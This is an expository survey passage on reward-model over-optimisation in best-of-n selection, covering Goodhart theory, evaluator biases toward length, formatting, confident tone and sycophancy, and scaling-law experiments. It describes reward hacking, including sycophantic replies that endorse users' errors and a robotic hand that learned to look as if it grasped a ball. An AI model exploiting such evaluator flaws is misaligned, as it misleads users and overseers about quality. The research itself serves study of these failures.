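Developers who train a model against a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. They hope the reward model's errors will stay small as long as the trained model's outputs stay close to the text people judged. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the penalty can keep those errors small.

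A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A theorem covers base models whose scores have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target average score and any positive limit on the divergence from the base model, however small, some altered version of the model reaches the target and stays within the limit.

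The proof constructs an altered model by taking a very high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above t to c/t. Those answers add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly c/t multiplied by the logarithm of how many times likelier they became. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, suppose the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The altered model gives such an answer once in 100,000 times. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, while the divergence is about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

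Kwa and colleagues show that if quality has a light tail, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. The score can therefore go to infinity while average quality stays close to the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds even if error and quality are not independent, but it does not show that training would find such a model. They think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too.

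Best-of-n could not follow this construction in practice, because it makes no answer more than n times likelier than before and the example requires a factor of ten trillion. A second pair of theorems is closer to what selection does. They assume that error and quality are independent, and that the system keeps only answers scoring above a threshold that rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the surviving answers returns to the base average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no ceiling, that average grows without limit. Gui and colleagues give the counterpart results for quality with a ceiling.

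Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling-7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings were too.

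Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also ran a search program that changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, as much as best-of-n with about 1.7 million samples, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a model reaches a huge average score with almost no divergence.

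The evidence favours light tails for these two models but is not conclusive. The measurements are of scores, not errors, and Kwa and colleagues argue that errors can be heavy-tailed even when scores are light-tailed, though they consider this unusual. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, independent noise cannot explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in those experiments probably depended on quality. In a footnote they allow for other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors when the open ones do not. The results for Starling-7B make dependence more plausible. Apparently the same reward model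 had roughly normal scores in one paper and made programs worse from the second sample in the other, and an independent error with any tail could not have done that. (The texts differed, so the comparison is not exact.)

### Errors that are largest on bad answers

A score's errors can average zero at every level of quality while their spread varies with quality. Suppose that half of a base model's answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The evaluator then ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 67% of the time.

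| n | Share of selected answers that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |

Accuracy peaks at three samples, falls back to the base rate by eight, and approaches zero as n grows. An answer that scores 2 is correct 67% of the time, but this drops to 14% at a score of 4 and under 2% at 5. Correct answers score one point higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more. A score of 5 is two and a half standard deviations above the mean for a wrong answer and four for a correct one. At scores this high, the wider spread of wrong answers outweighs the one-point advantage of correct ones.

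Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal and their spread is largest at one level of quality, V(n) approaches that level as n grows. The log-likelihood of a score s contains a term in s² that depends only on the spread, while quality enters first through a term in s. At very high scores the s² term dominates, however small the difference in spread. Best-of-n therefore converges to the worst answers if the spread is largest on them. This happens, for example, when the score is quality multiplied by a random factor and the worst quality lies further below zero than the best lies above it.

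In their simulations of this kind of error, uneven noise was harmful only when it was greater on bad answers. In four of the six conditions of that kind, quality peaked and then fell as n increased. After the largest fall, best-of-n did worse than random choice. In one of the four conditions where quality fell, the evaluator still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. In all six conditions with more noise on good answers, quality was highest at n = 512, the largest number tested.

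Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which quality has no upper limit. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The evaluator scores answers exactly if their quality is more than one point from the average, and adds a normally distributed error with variance 4 to the scores of the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But a score of 10 comes far more often from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an answer of quality 10, so as the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers that pass it falls back to the average for all answers. Evidence that an evaluator is unbiased and has light-tailed errors therefore does not rule out a fall in quality.

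The score's errors might be larger for bad answers because bad answers vary more. Correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones range from gibberish to careful arguments with one hidden slip. An evaluator would easily reject the gibberish but might rate some of the careful arguments very highly. This is a conjecture about real evaluators, and the theorem does not depend on it.

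### Answers unlike those the evaluator learned from

Extremal failure is another way for error to depend on the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. First, the relation people learned may have been too simple, such as a straight line fitted where the true curve was nearly straight, and selection then moves to values where the curve bends. Second, the relation may be different in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge can read too low above the speed it was designed for, so a formula that predicts damage from its readings fails in the strongest winds even if it was right for every ordinary day. The worked example in the preceding section, where the quality curve breaks at the 95th percentile, has the same form.

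*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between noise and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise is present in the ordinary range, where a researcher can measure and allow for it. Extremal failure involves a sharp change outside that range, so it is harder to anticipate.

In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the base model, so an answer can fall outside the range of the proxy reward model's training data only by being unusual for the base model. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on about 90,000 pairs of base-model answers, spread across many prompts. That data would contain few answers as unusual as the winner among 60,000 answers to one prompt, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Its errors on such answers may go in either direction, and selection picks out the answers it overrates.

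Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to be the main reason their gold scores fell. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better may learn that longer is better without limit. This view fits Kwa and colleagues' conclusion that error and quality were dependent, but it is an interpretation. Gao and colleagues' experiments varied the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, and did not separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from other sources of error.

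Extremal failure can explain any pattern, including a fall in quality below the base model's average. But to explain such a fall, we have to assume that the overrated answers among the highest-scoring ones are bad enough to outweigh the good ones, and the theory does not supply that assumption. If many of the highest-scoring answers are excellent, quality may level off or keep rising.

### Features that accompany quality without producing it

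Suppose thorough answers tend to be good and to list many sources, and an evaluator counts the sources. Gao and colleagues describe reward models that rely on such features as a case of causal failure. In the original definitions, however, Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal" for interventions, so the term does not apply when a system only selects. They classify selection based on a mistaken causal picture as either a worse case of noise or an extremal failure.

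Selecting answers with many sources can improve quality even when instructing the model to list more sources does not. Suppose thoroughness is normally distributed with variance 1, quality equals thoroughness, and the number of sources, on a suitable scale, equals thoroughness plus independent noise with the same variance. Selecting the answer with the most sources out of 16 then gives an average quality of 1.25, as in the example with noise, because answers with more sources are more thorough on average. If the developer instead instructs the base model to list more sources, every count goes up but thoroughness stays the same, so quality does not improve.

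Selection also gains nothing if all the candidates are equally thorough, because the remaining differences in the number of sources then have nothing to do with quality. Manheim and Garrabrant note that, in general, a proxy and a goal are uncorrelated once their shared cause is held fixed. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, which may differ much less in thoroughness than answers to different prompts. An evaluator can therefore do well on a test that compares answers across prompts but be nearly useless for choosing among 16 answers to the same prompt.

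Neither case makes true quality rise to a peak and then fall. Relying on a feature that merely accompanies quality shrinks or removes the gains, and Gao and colleagues likewise expect this failure to look like noise in their experiments. Quality falls only if too much of the feature also does harm, for instance if answers with very many sources tend to contain invented ones.

### Candidates shaped to win the score

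Adversarial failure requires someone whose aims differ from the user's and who can influence the candidate answers. Best-of-n does not introduce such a person, and because the evaluator scores only finished answers, any influence has to come before the answers are finished. Someone who controls some of the text that the base model reads might cause it to write answers that suit them and that the evaluator overrates. Earlier training against a similar evaluator can also lead the model to write answers that the evaluator overrates, without anyone intending it.

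Selection then makes any trait that the score wrongly rewards more common in the chosen answers. If one candidate in 1,000 has a trait that always gets the highest score, a user who takes a single answer sees it 0.1% of the time, compared with 6% under best-of-64 and 63% under best-of-1,000. The theorems about tails don't apply here, because they assume that errors are independent of quality, and someone has deliberately tied these errors to particular answers.

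Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, so they did not expect adversarial failure in their results. They warn that the patterns they found may not hold for more capable models. The absence of adversarial failure in 2022 is therefore poor evidence about later systems.

Such a trait can also be hard to find in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a model in which the other party's aim and the trait it promotes are uncorrelated across all the options but correlated among those the decision-maker selects. A developer who reads a few hundred random answers from the base model could easily miss a trait that appears in one answer in 1,000, even if most answers users receive have it.

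## Surface features that raise a score

Some features raise an answer's score whether or not the answer is right. The best-documented ones are length, lists and headings, a confident tone, agreement with the user, and technical vocabulary. The winning pendulum answer in the opening example was long, had headings, and sounded sure. These features are a practical example of errors that depend on the answer. They are easier to study than the tails of an error distribution because a researcher can add one to an answer without changing the content and measure the change in score.

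### How the preference gets in

If people tended to choose longer answers in the training comparisons, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict their choices better. People may have chosen those answers because they contained more information, or because length itself impressed them. The comparisons alone don't show which, so the reward model may also give higher scores for length when the extra words add no information.

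In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

To test how these patterns affected reward models' choices, they created pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three language-model judges chose between the versions, with 100 questions for each of five features, and three people judged every pair. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward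 model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

An evaluator can also choose the wrong answer because it misjudges correctness, even when style has no influence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore tests judges and reward models for 12 kinds of bias using only pairs that the evaluator originally judged correctly.

### Length

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots score against length for 4,000 model outputs, using a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and finds a strong correlation. That could be legitimate if the longer outputs were better. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version was meant to add only words, but the reward models still scored it higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human raters preferred it in only 33.7%. The human figure is shaky because the reported agreement rate for length implies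 that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the pairs that had a majority.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but lowered its score only to 4.47. When the wrong sentence also ended with a stock clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

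Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer, about 480 words. An older model did no better than chance on the first kind of pair but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. Best-of-n with such a reward model would favour short wrong answers over long correct ones.

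### Lists and formatting

*RM-Bench* measures how far style can override content. For each of 1,327 prompts, Liu and colleagues prepared a good answer and a bad one, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). They tested nearly 40 reward models on every combination. For four of these models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the good answer higher.

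| Reward model | Good answer longer or more formatted | Same style | Bad answer longer or more formatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average. It scored 46.6% in the last column, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the advantage in style roughly cancelled the difference in content. On the same measure, it scored only 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. When Gui and colleagues used Eurus-RM-7B as the reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at two samples. The model's bias toward style could have contributed, though neither experiment tests this. SOLAR shows the opposite preference, so the bias isn't universal.

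Part of the effect may come from rewarding information. Liu and colleagues made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which cut answers to the chat questions from over 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 40. A detailed answer with one error may contain many true statements that the concise one lacks.

The pattern has persisted. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an uncorrected reward model scored 87.6%, 70.0% and 42.0% on the same three measures.

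Language-model judges also tend to prefer Markdown. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared Markdown and plain versions of identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose the Markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators averaged 57%. With so few pairs, each rate could easily be off by 15 points, so a judge at 73% might not differ from people, but one at 97% almost certainly does.

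Bharadwaj and colleagues found a different result for lists. Their reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it at about the same rate, and the models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. Here the reward models seem to have learned a preference that human raters share.

### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the accuracy of the five reward models by 22.6% on average across four sets of questions. When both answers were wrong, every model tended to give the one without the hedge a higher score.

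A reader may reasonably prefer a correct answer without a hedge, but a wrong answer is worse without one, because the hedge would have warned the reader to check. In best-of-n, a bonus for confidence could help if the base model hedges mainly when it is wrong. It does harm when the model hedges right and wrong answers equally often, since the bonus then goes to whichever candidate happens to omit the hedge. Fein and colleagues measure the bias but don't trace it to particular training comparisons. One plausible source is that correct answers are hedged less often, so directness helps predict which answer people chose.

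Tone can affect a judge's score more than factual accuracy does. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one model's answers to a standard set of questions and made altered versions of the whole set, each changed in one way. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge each version against GPT-4's answers.

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
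| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

People would probably mark down the sarcastic answers too. A penalty for brevity almost five times the penalty for a serious error is harder to defend. Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to grade style, correctness and other criteria separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, the style grade correlated with the overall score at 0.999, against 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style caused the verdict, since a judge may also give a good style grade to an answer it rates highly for other reasons.

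### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model endorses what the user already believes, even if it is false. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for it with opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. Language-model judges chose the more agreeable response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, and people chose it in about 50%. Reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. An evaluator can therefore choose agreeable responses about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

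In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had included a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the wrong answer had the higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, since only these comparisons can teach a reward model to score agreement above correction. A rater may choose the agreeable reply because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies.

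They also see their analysis as a reason to replace human ratings with explicit rules or model feedback, but this doesn't reliably remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

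### Jargon and vague breadth

Reward models scored the jargon-heavy version of an answer higher in 47.5% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. That is just under half, but more than twice the 20.9% of pairs in which most people preferred it. The training comparisons also tilt slightly towards jargon, at 54.4%. This tilt may partly reflect the kind of question asked, because an expert's question often deserves a technical answer, and a reward model trained on such comparisons may also score jargon higher in answers to non-experts.

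They found a similar problem with answers that mention many aspects of a question but explain none. The reward models scored these vague answers above specific ones in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. The questions were about language-processing research, and the human raters were the researchers themselves, who would be more likely than most users to notice the lack of substance. Some judges have even given high marks to text with no relevant content.

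### From pairs of answers to the best of n

Best-of-n can turn a modest preference between two answers into a large one. Suppose half of a base model's answers contain a list, scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds half a point for a list. A random answer with a list then outscores a random answer without one 64% of the time.

| n | Selected answers that contain a list |
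| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 64 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

The share keeps rising because lists become more common as scores rise. At a score of 3, answers with lists outnumber the others by four to one. If the scores had exponential tails instead, the ratio would eventually stop growing.

Shapira and colleagues give a formula for the effect of selection on any feature g of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user:

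E[g among selected answers] − E[g among all answers] = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

Here U is the answer's quantile in the evaluator's ranking. The formula follows from the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1), which acts as a weight that averages 1 over all answers. If the base model always or never shows a feature, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change how common the feature is. A feature that lowers the average score can still become more common under strong selection if a few answers with it score extremely high, and a test on ordinary pairs would miss this.

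*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested best-of-n selection with four reward models, each choosing among answers written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold type or lists increased under all four. The effect was typically stronger with the three reward models trained on data with deliberately added formatting biases, but it also appeared with the fourth, which was trained without such data.

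Shapira and colleagues split their prompts by whether replies that agreed with the user's error or replies that corrected it scored higher on average, then ran best-of-n on each group. As n increased, the selected replies endorsed the error more often in the group where agreeing replies scored higher, and less often in the group where correcting replies did. The second group was larger, so selection made replies more truthful on most prompts, and an average over all prompts could hide the minority on which it made them less truthful.

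The figures for length, confidence and jargon come from pairwise comparisons, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size at a particular n.

### When the bias outweighs the benefit

Selecting for a useless feature need not leave the user worse off, because the same score also selects for substance. Let an answer's substance q and its length L be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The evaluator's score is q + bL, where b is the weight it gives to length, and the true benefit to the reader is q − cL, where c is the cost of length. If e(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected substance and length are

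q: e(n) / √(1 + b²)

L: b · e(n) / √(1 + b²)

and the net benefit is e(n) · (1 − bc) / √(1 + b²). Selection is therefore harmful on average exactly when b·c is greater than 1.

For n = 16, e(n) is 1.77. With b = 0.5, the winner has 1.58 standard deviations more substance than a random answer and is 0.79 standard deviations longer, so if c = 0.6, the net gain is 1.11. With b = 2, the winner has only 0.79 standard deviations more substance and is 1.58 longer, so the same c gives a net loss of about 0.16. At n = 64, the net loss grows to 0.21.

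In this example, more samples either always help or always hurt. For quality to rise and then fall, the harm from extra length has to grow faster than the length. Suppose the average length suits the reader best and the benefit is q − L²/2, with b = 1. The selected answer is then better than a random one by 0.59 at n = 4, by 0.66 at n = 10 and by 0.48 at n = 64, but worse by 0.12 at n = 1,000. A little extra length does hardly any harm, so at first the gain in substance outweighs it.

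The weight b equals the score's correlation with length divided by its correlation with substance, even if the score also contains independent noise. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the correlation with length for five reward models on a set of general instructions, and its average size, ignoring sign, was 0.316. If everything else in the score were substance, b would be about 0.33, and selection would do harm only if c were above 3. But if the score's correlation with substance is also about 0.3, b is close to 1. The same preference for length is therefore more dangerous on tasks where the evaluator is poor at detecting errors, which fits the low *RM-Bench* results for mathematics and code. (The 0.316 pools answers to different prompts, and the correlation among answers to one prompt may be quite different.)

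When selection becomes harmful also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their substance varies only half as much as their length, on the scales used here, selection becomes harmful once b·c exceeds one quarter. This could happen on easy questions, where the candidates are about equally good and length determines which one is selected.

Unlike q and L here, real features are not independent of one another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. An evaluator that rewards length would therefore tend to select against responses that side with the person, and removing its preference for length might make it select them more often.

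A similar trade-off appeared in training. A length penalty shortened a model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training intervenes on length, as in causal Goodhart failure, so these figures don't carry over to selection.

### Readers who want length or formatting

Preferring longer or better-formatted answers is not always an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias, but notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that people tend to favour longer answers, but adds that the longer answers they choose are not necessarily better. This is compatible with the raters mostly rejecting padded answers, because a naturally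 longer answer, unlike a padded one, usually contains more information.

For a reader who values length, c is negative in the example. Suppose the preference is mild, with c = −0.3, so that the benefit is q + 0.3L. The ideal evaluator then gives length a weight of 0.3. An evaluator that ignores length achieves 96% of the possible gain, while one that exaggerates the preference, with b = 2, achieves 69%.

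People also choose short, plain answers often enough for researchers to build tests from those choices. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched a large collection of user votes and kept 1,000 pairs in which the user preferred one answer to another that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. An evaluator that gives a fixed bonus for length will tend to choose the wrong answer for these users, and one that applies a fixed penalty will tend to do the same for users who want detail. A correction for length or style can therefore go too far the other way, as the newer reward models did with padded mathematics answers.

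Whether a preference counts as an error also depends on what the user wants from the answer. If the user wants an answer that readers enjoy, lists that most readers like make it better. If the user wants accuracy, readers' approval does not justify rewarding agreement with a false belief, because those readers may hold the same belief.

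## Evidence from reward models and human readers

Plotting true quality against n takes many human judgments because neighbouring points on the curve differ so little. Distinguishing a 52% preference from an even split, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons, and each n needs its own measurement. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgments by using a large reward model instead of human readers. Tests with human readers cover fewer values of n, but they are the only way to find out whether people notice the same rise and fall in quality.

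### A reward model in place of readers

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The base model, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the experimenters marked whichever answer had the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (The experimenters also trained two smaller ones but dropped them, because they did little better than chance.)

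These labels are less noisy than human labels would be, because the gold model always ranks the same pair the same way and detects tiny differences. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels instead of always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and got noisier results.

The experimenters then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the selected answer. They normalized the gold scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's answers, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the base model's average. As n increased, the average gold score across many prompts rose and then fell.

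### The fitted law

The gold scores closely followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the average gold score of the selected answers, and KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the base model. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β. Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. The selected answers return to the base model's average quality at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

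If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

This curve is very flat near its peak, so over-optimisation of this kind wastes a lot of compute before it does much damage. Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the possible gain, and drawing seven times as many samples as the peak requires loses only 5% of it. With these constants, selection would have to reach 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, before the result was no better than a random answer.

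Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the curve fitted to the smaller n predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. Still, the formula was not derived from theory, and it must eventually fail because it predicts that quality falls without limit, while there is a limit to how bad a real answer can be.

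The law also doesn't help a developer who sees only proxy scores, because fitting α and β requires gold scores and the experimenters could not find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy score grows. They suggest that the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score measures how much selection loses to noise, and that β mostly measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers.

### Larger evaluators and more comparisons

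With the training data fixed, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its number of parameters. β fell as the proxy grew, and under the formula even a moderate fall has a large effect. Halving β in the example, from 0.25 to 0.125, would double the height of the peak and move it from 147 samples to about 24 million, far more than anyone would generate for one question.

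Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the constants did not follow a similarly regular trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Test loss measures prediction error, and pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered its test loss, from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

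Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data. Results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested more reward models at a much smaller n. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks that included mathematics, code and factual questions. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicts much of how well a reward model selects when n is 16, though not necessarily at larger n.

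Answers from a base model with 6 billion parameters started out better than those from the 1.2-billion model and gained less from selection. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model was apparently no better at producing answers that exploit the proxy. This is only weak evidence about larger models in general, because the comparison covers just two sizes.

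### The same proxies used for training

Reinforcement learning against these proxies also made gold scores rise and then fall, but along a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). This happened at much larger divergences, because each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes add up.

Comparing the two methods at equal KL is therefore misleading. They looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. Training initially had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. Penalizing divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

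### What a gold model cannot detect

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their experiment, which is that it measures how selection widens the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a synthetic experiment, that hand would count as a success if the gold model scored it as one.

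One riddle from their data, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows that this second gap is real. The proxy for this riddle had 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole for finding fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
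| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The curve is smooth only when the scores are averaged over many questions. On this riddle, the gold score jumps up and down, and it is highest for the pothole, although the correct answer is the sponge. The gold score is higher for the answer chosen from 30,000 samples than for the one chosen from 10, but a person would not rate it higher.

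The proxy and gold models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold score stays high and the experiment understates the harm. All the main results come from one set of instruction prompts, though Gao and colleagues report similar curves for the questions used in WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing system.

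### A larger version four years later

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing rule for data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They kept the synthetic design but used newer and larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 prompts the proxies had not seen and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n up to 8,192.

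If M is the number of comparisons, the height of the peak closely followed

a + b√(log M).

For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which fitted better. For the larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better. Curves proportional to M or to its square root fitted badly in every case.

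Either way, each additional comparison helps less. If going from 600 comparisons to 3,000 raises the peak by a certain amount, raising it by the same amount again takes about 18,000 comparisons, and a third such increase takes about 130,000.

Aouad and colleagues derive this from a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. A system that diverges from the base model by at most K nats, and has learned from M comparisons, can then gain no more than

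σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts. A small divergence can only move the average of a normal quantity a little, which gives σ√(2K), or 2.8 standard deviations at 4 nats. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The system knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm.

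The bound explains why quality stops improving, since divergence beyond log(pM) gives no further gain, but not why quality falls. It also treats the answers as unrelated, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model works by generalising from one answer to another.

One version of the experiments used noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold ranking. The same trend appeared with a slightly looser fit, so it probably did not depend on the clean labels used in 2022. The experiments still included no human readers, and the fitted rule describes the height of the peak but not how quickly quality drops after it.

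### Summaries chosen for people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested best-of-n with human judges two years before the synthetic experiment. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote many short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers picked one from up to 2,048 candidates using either ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, or one of three reward models. Labellers then judged the selected summaries.

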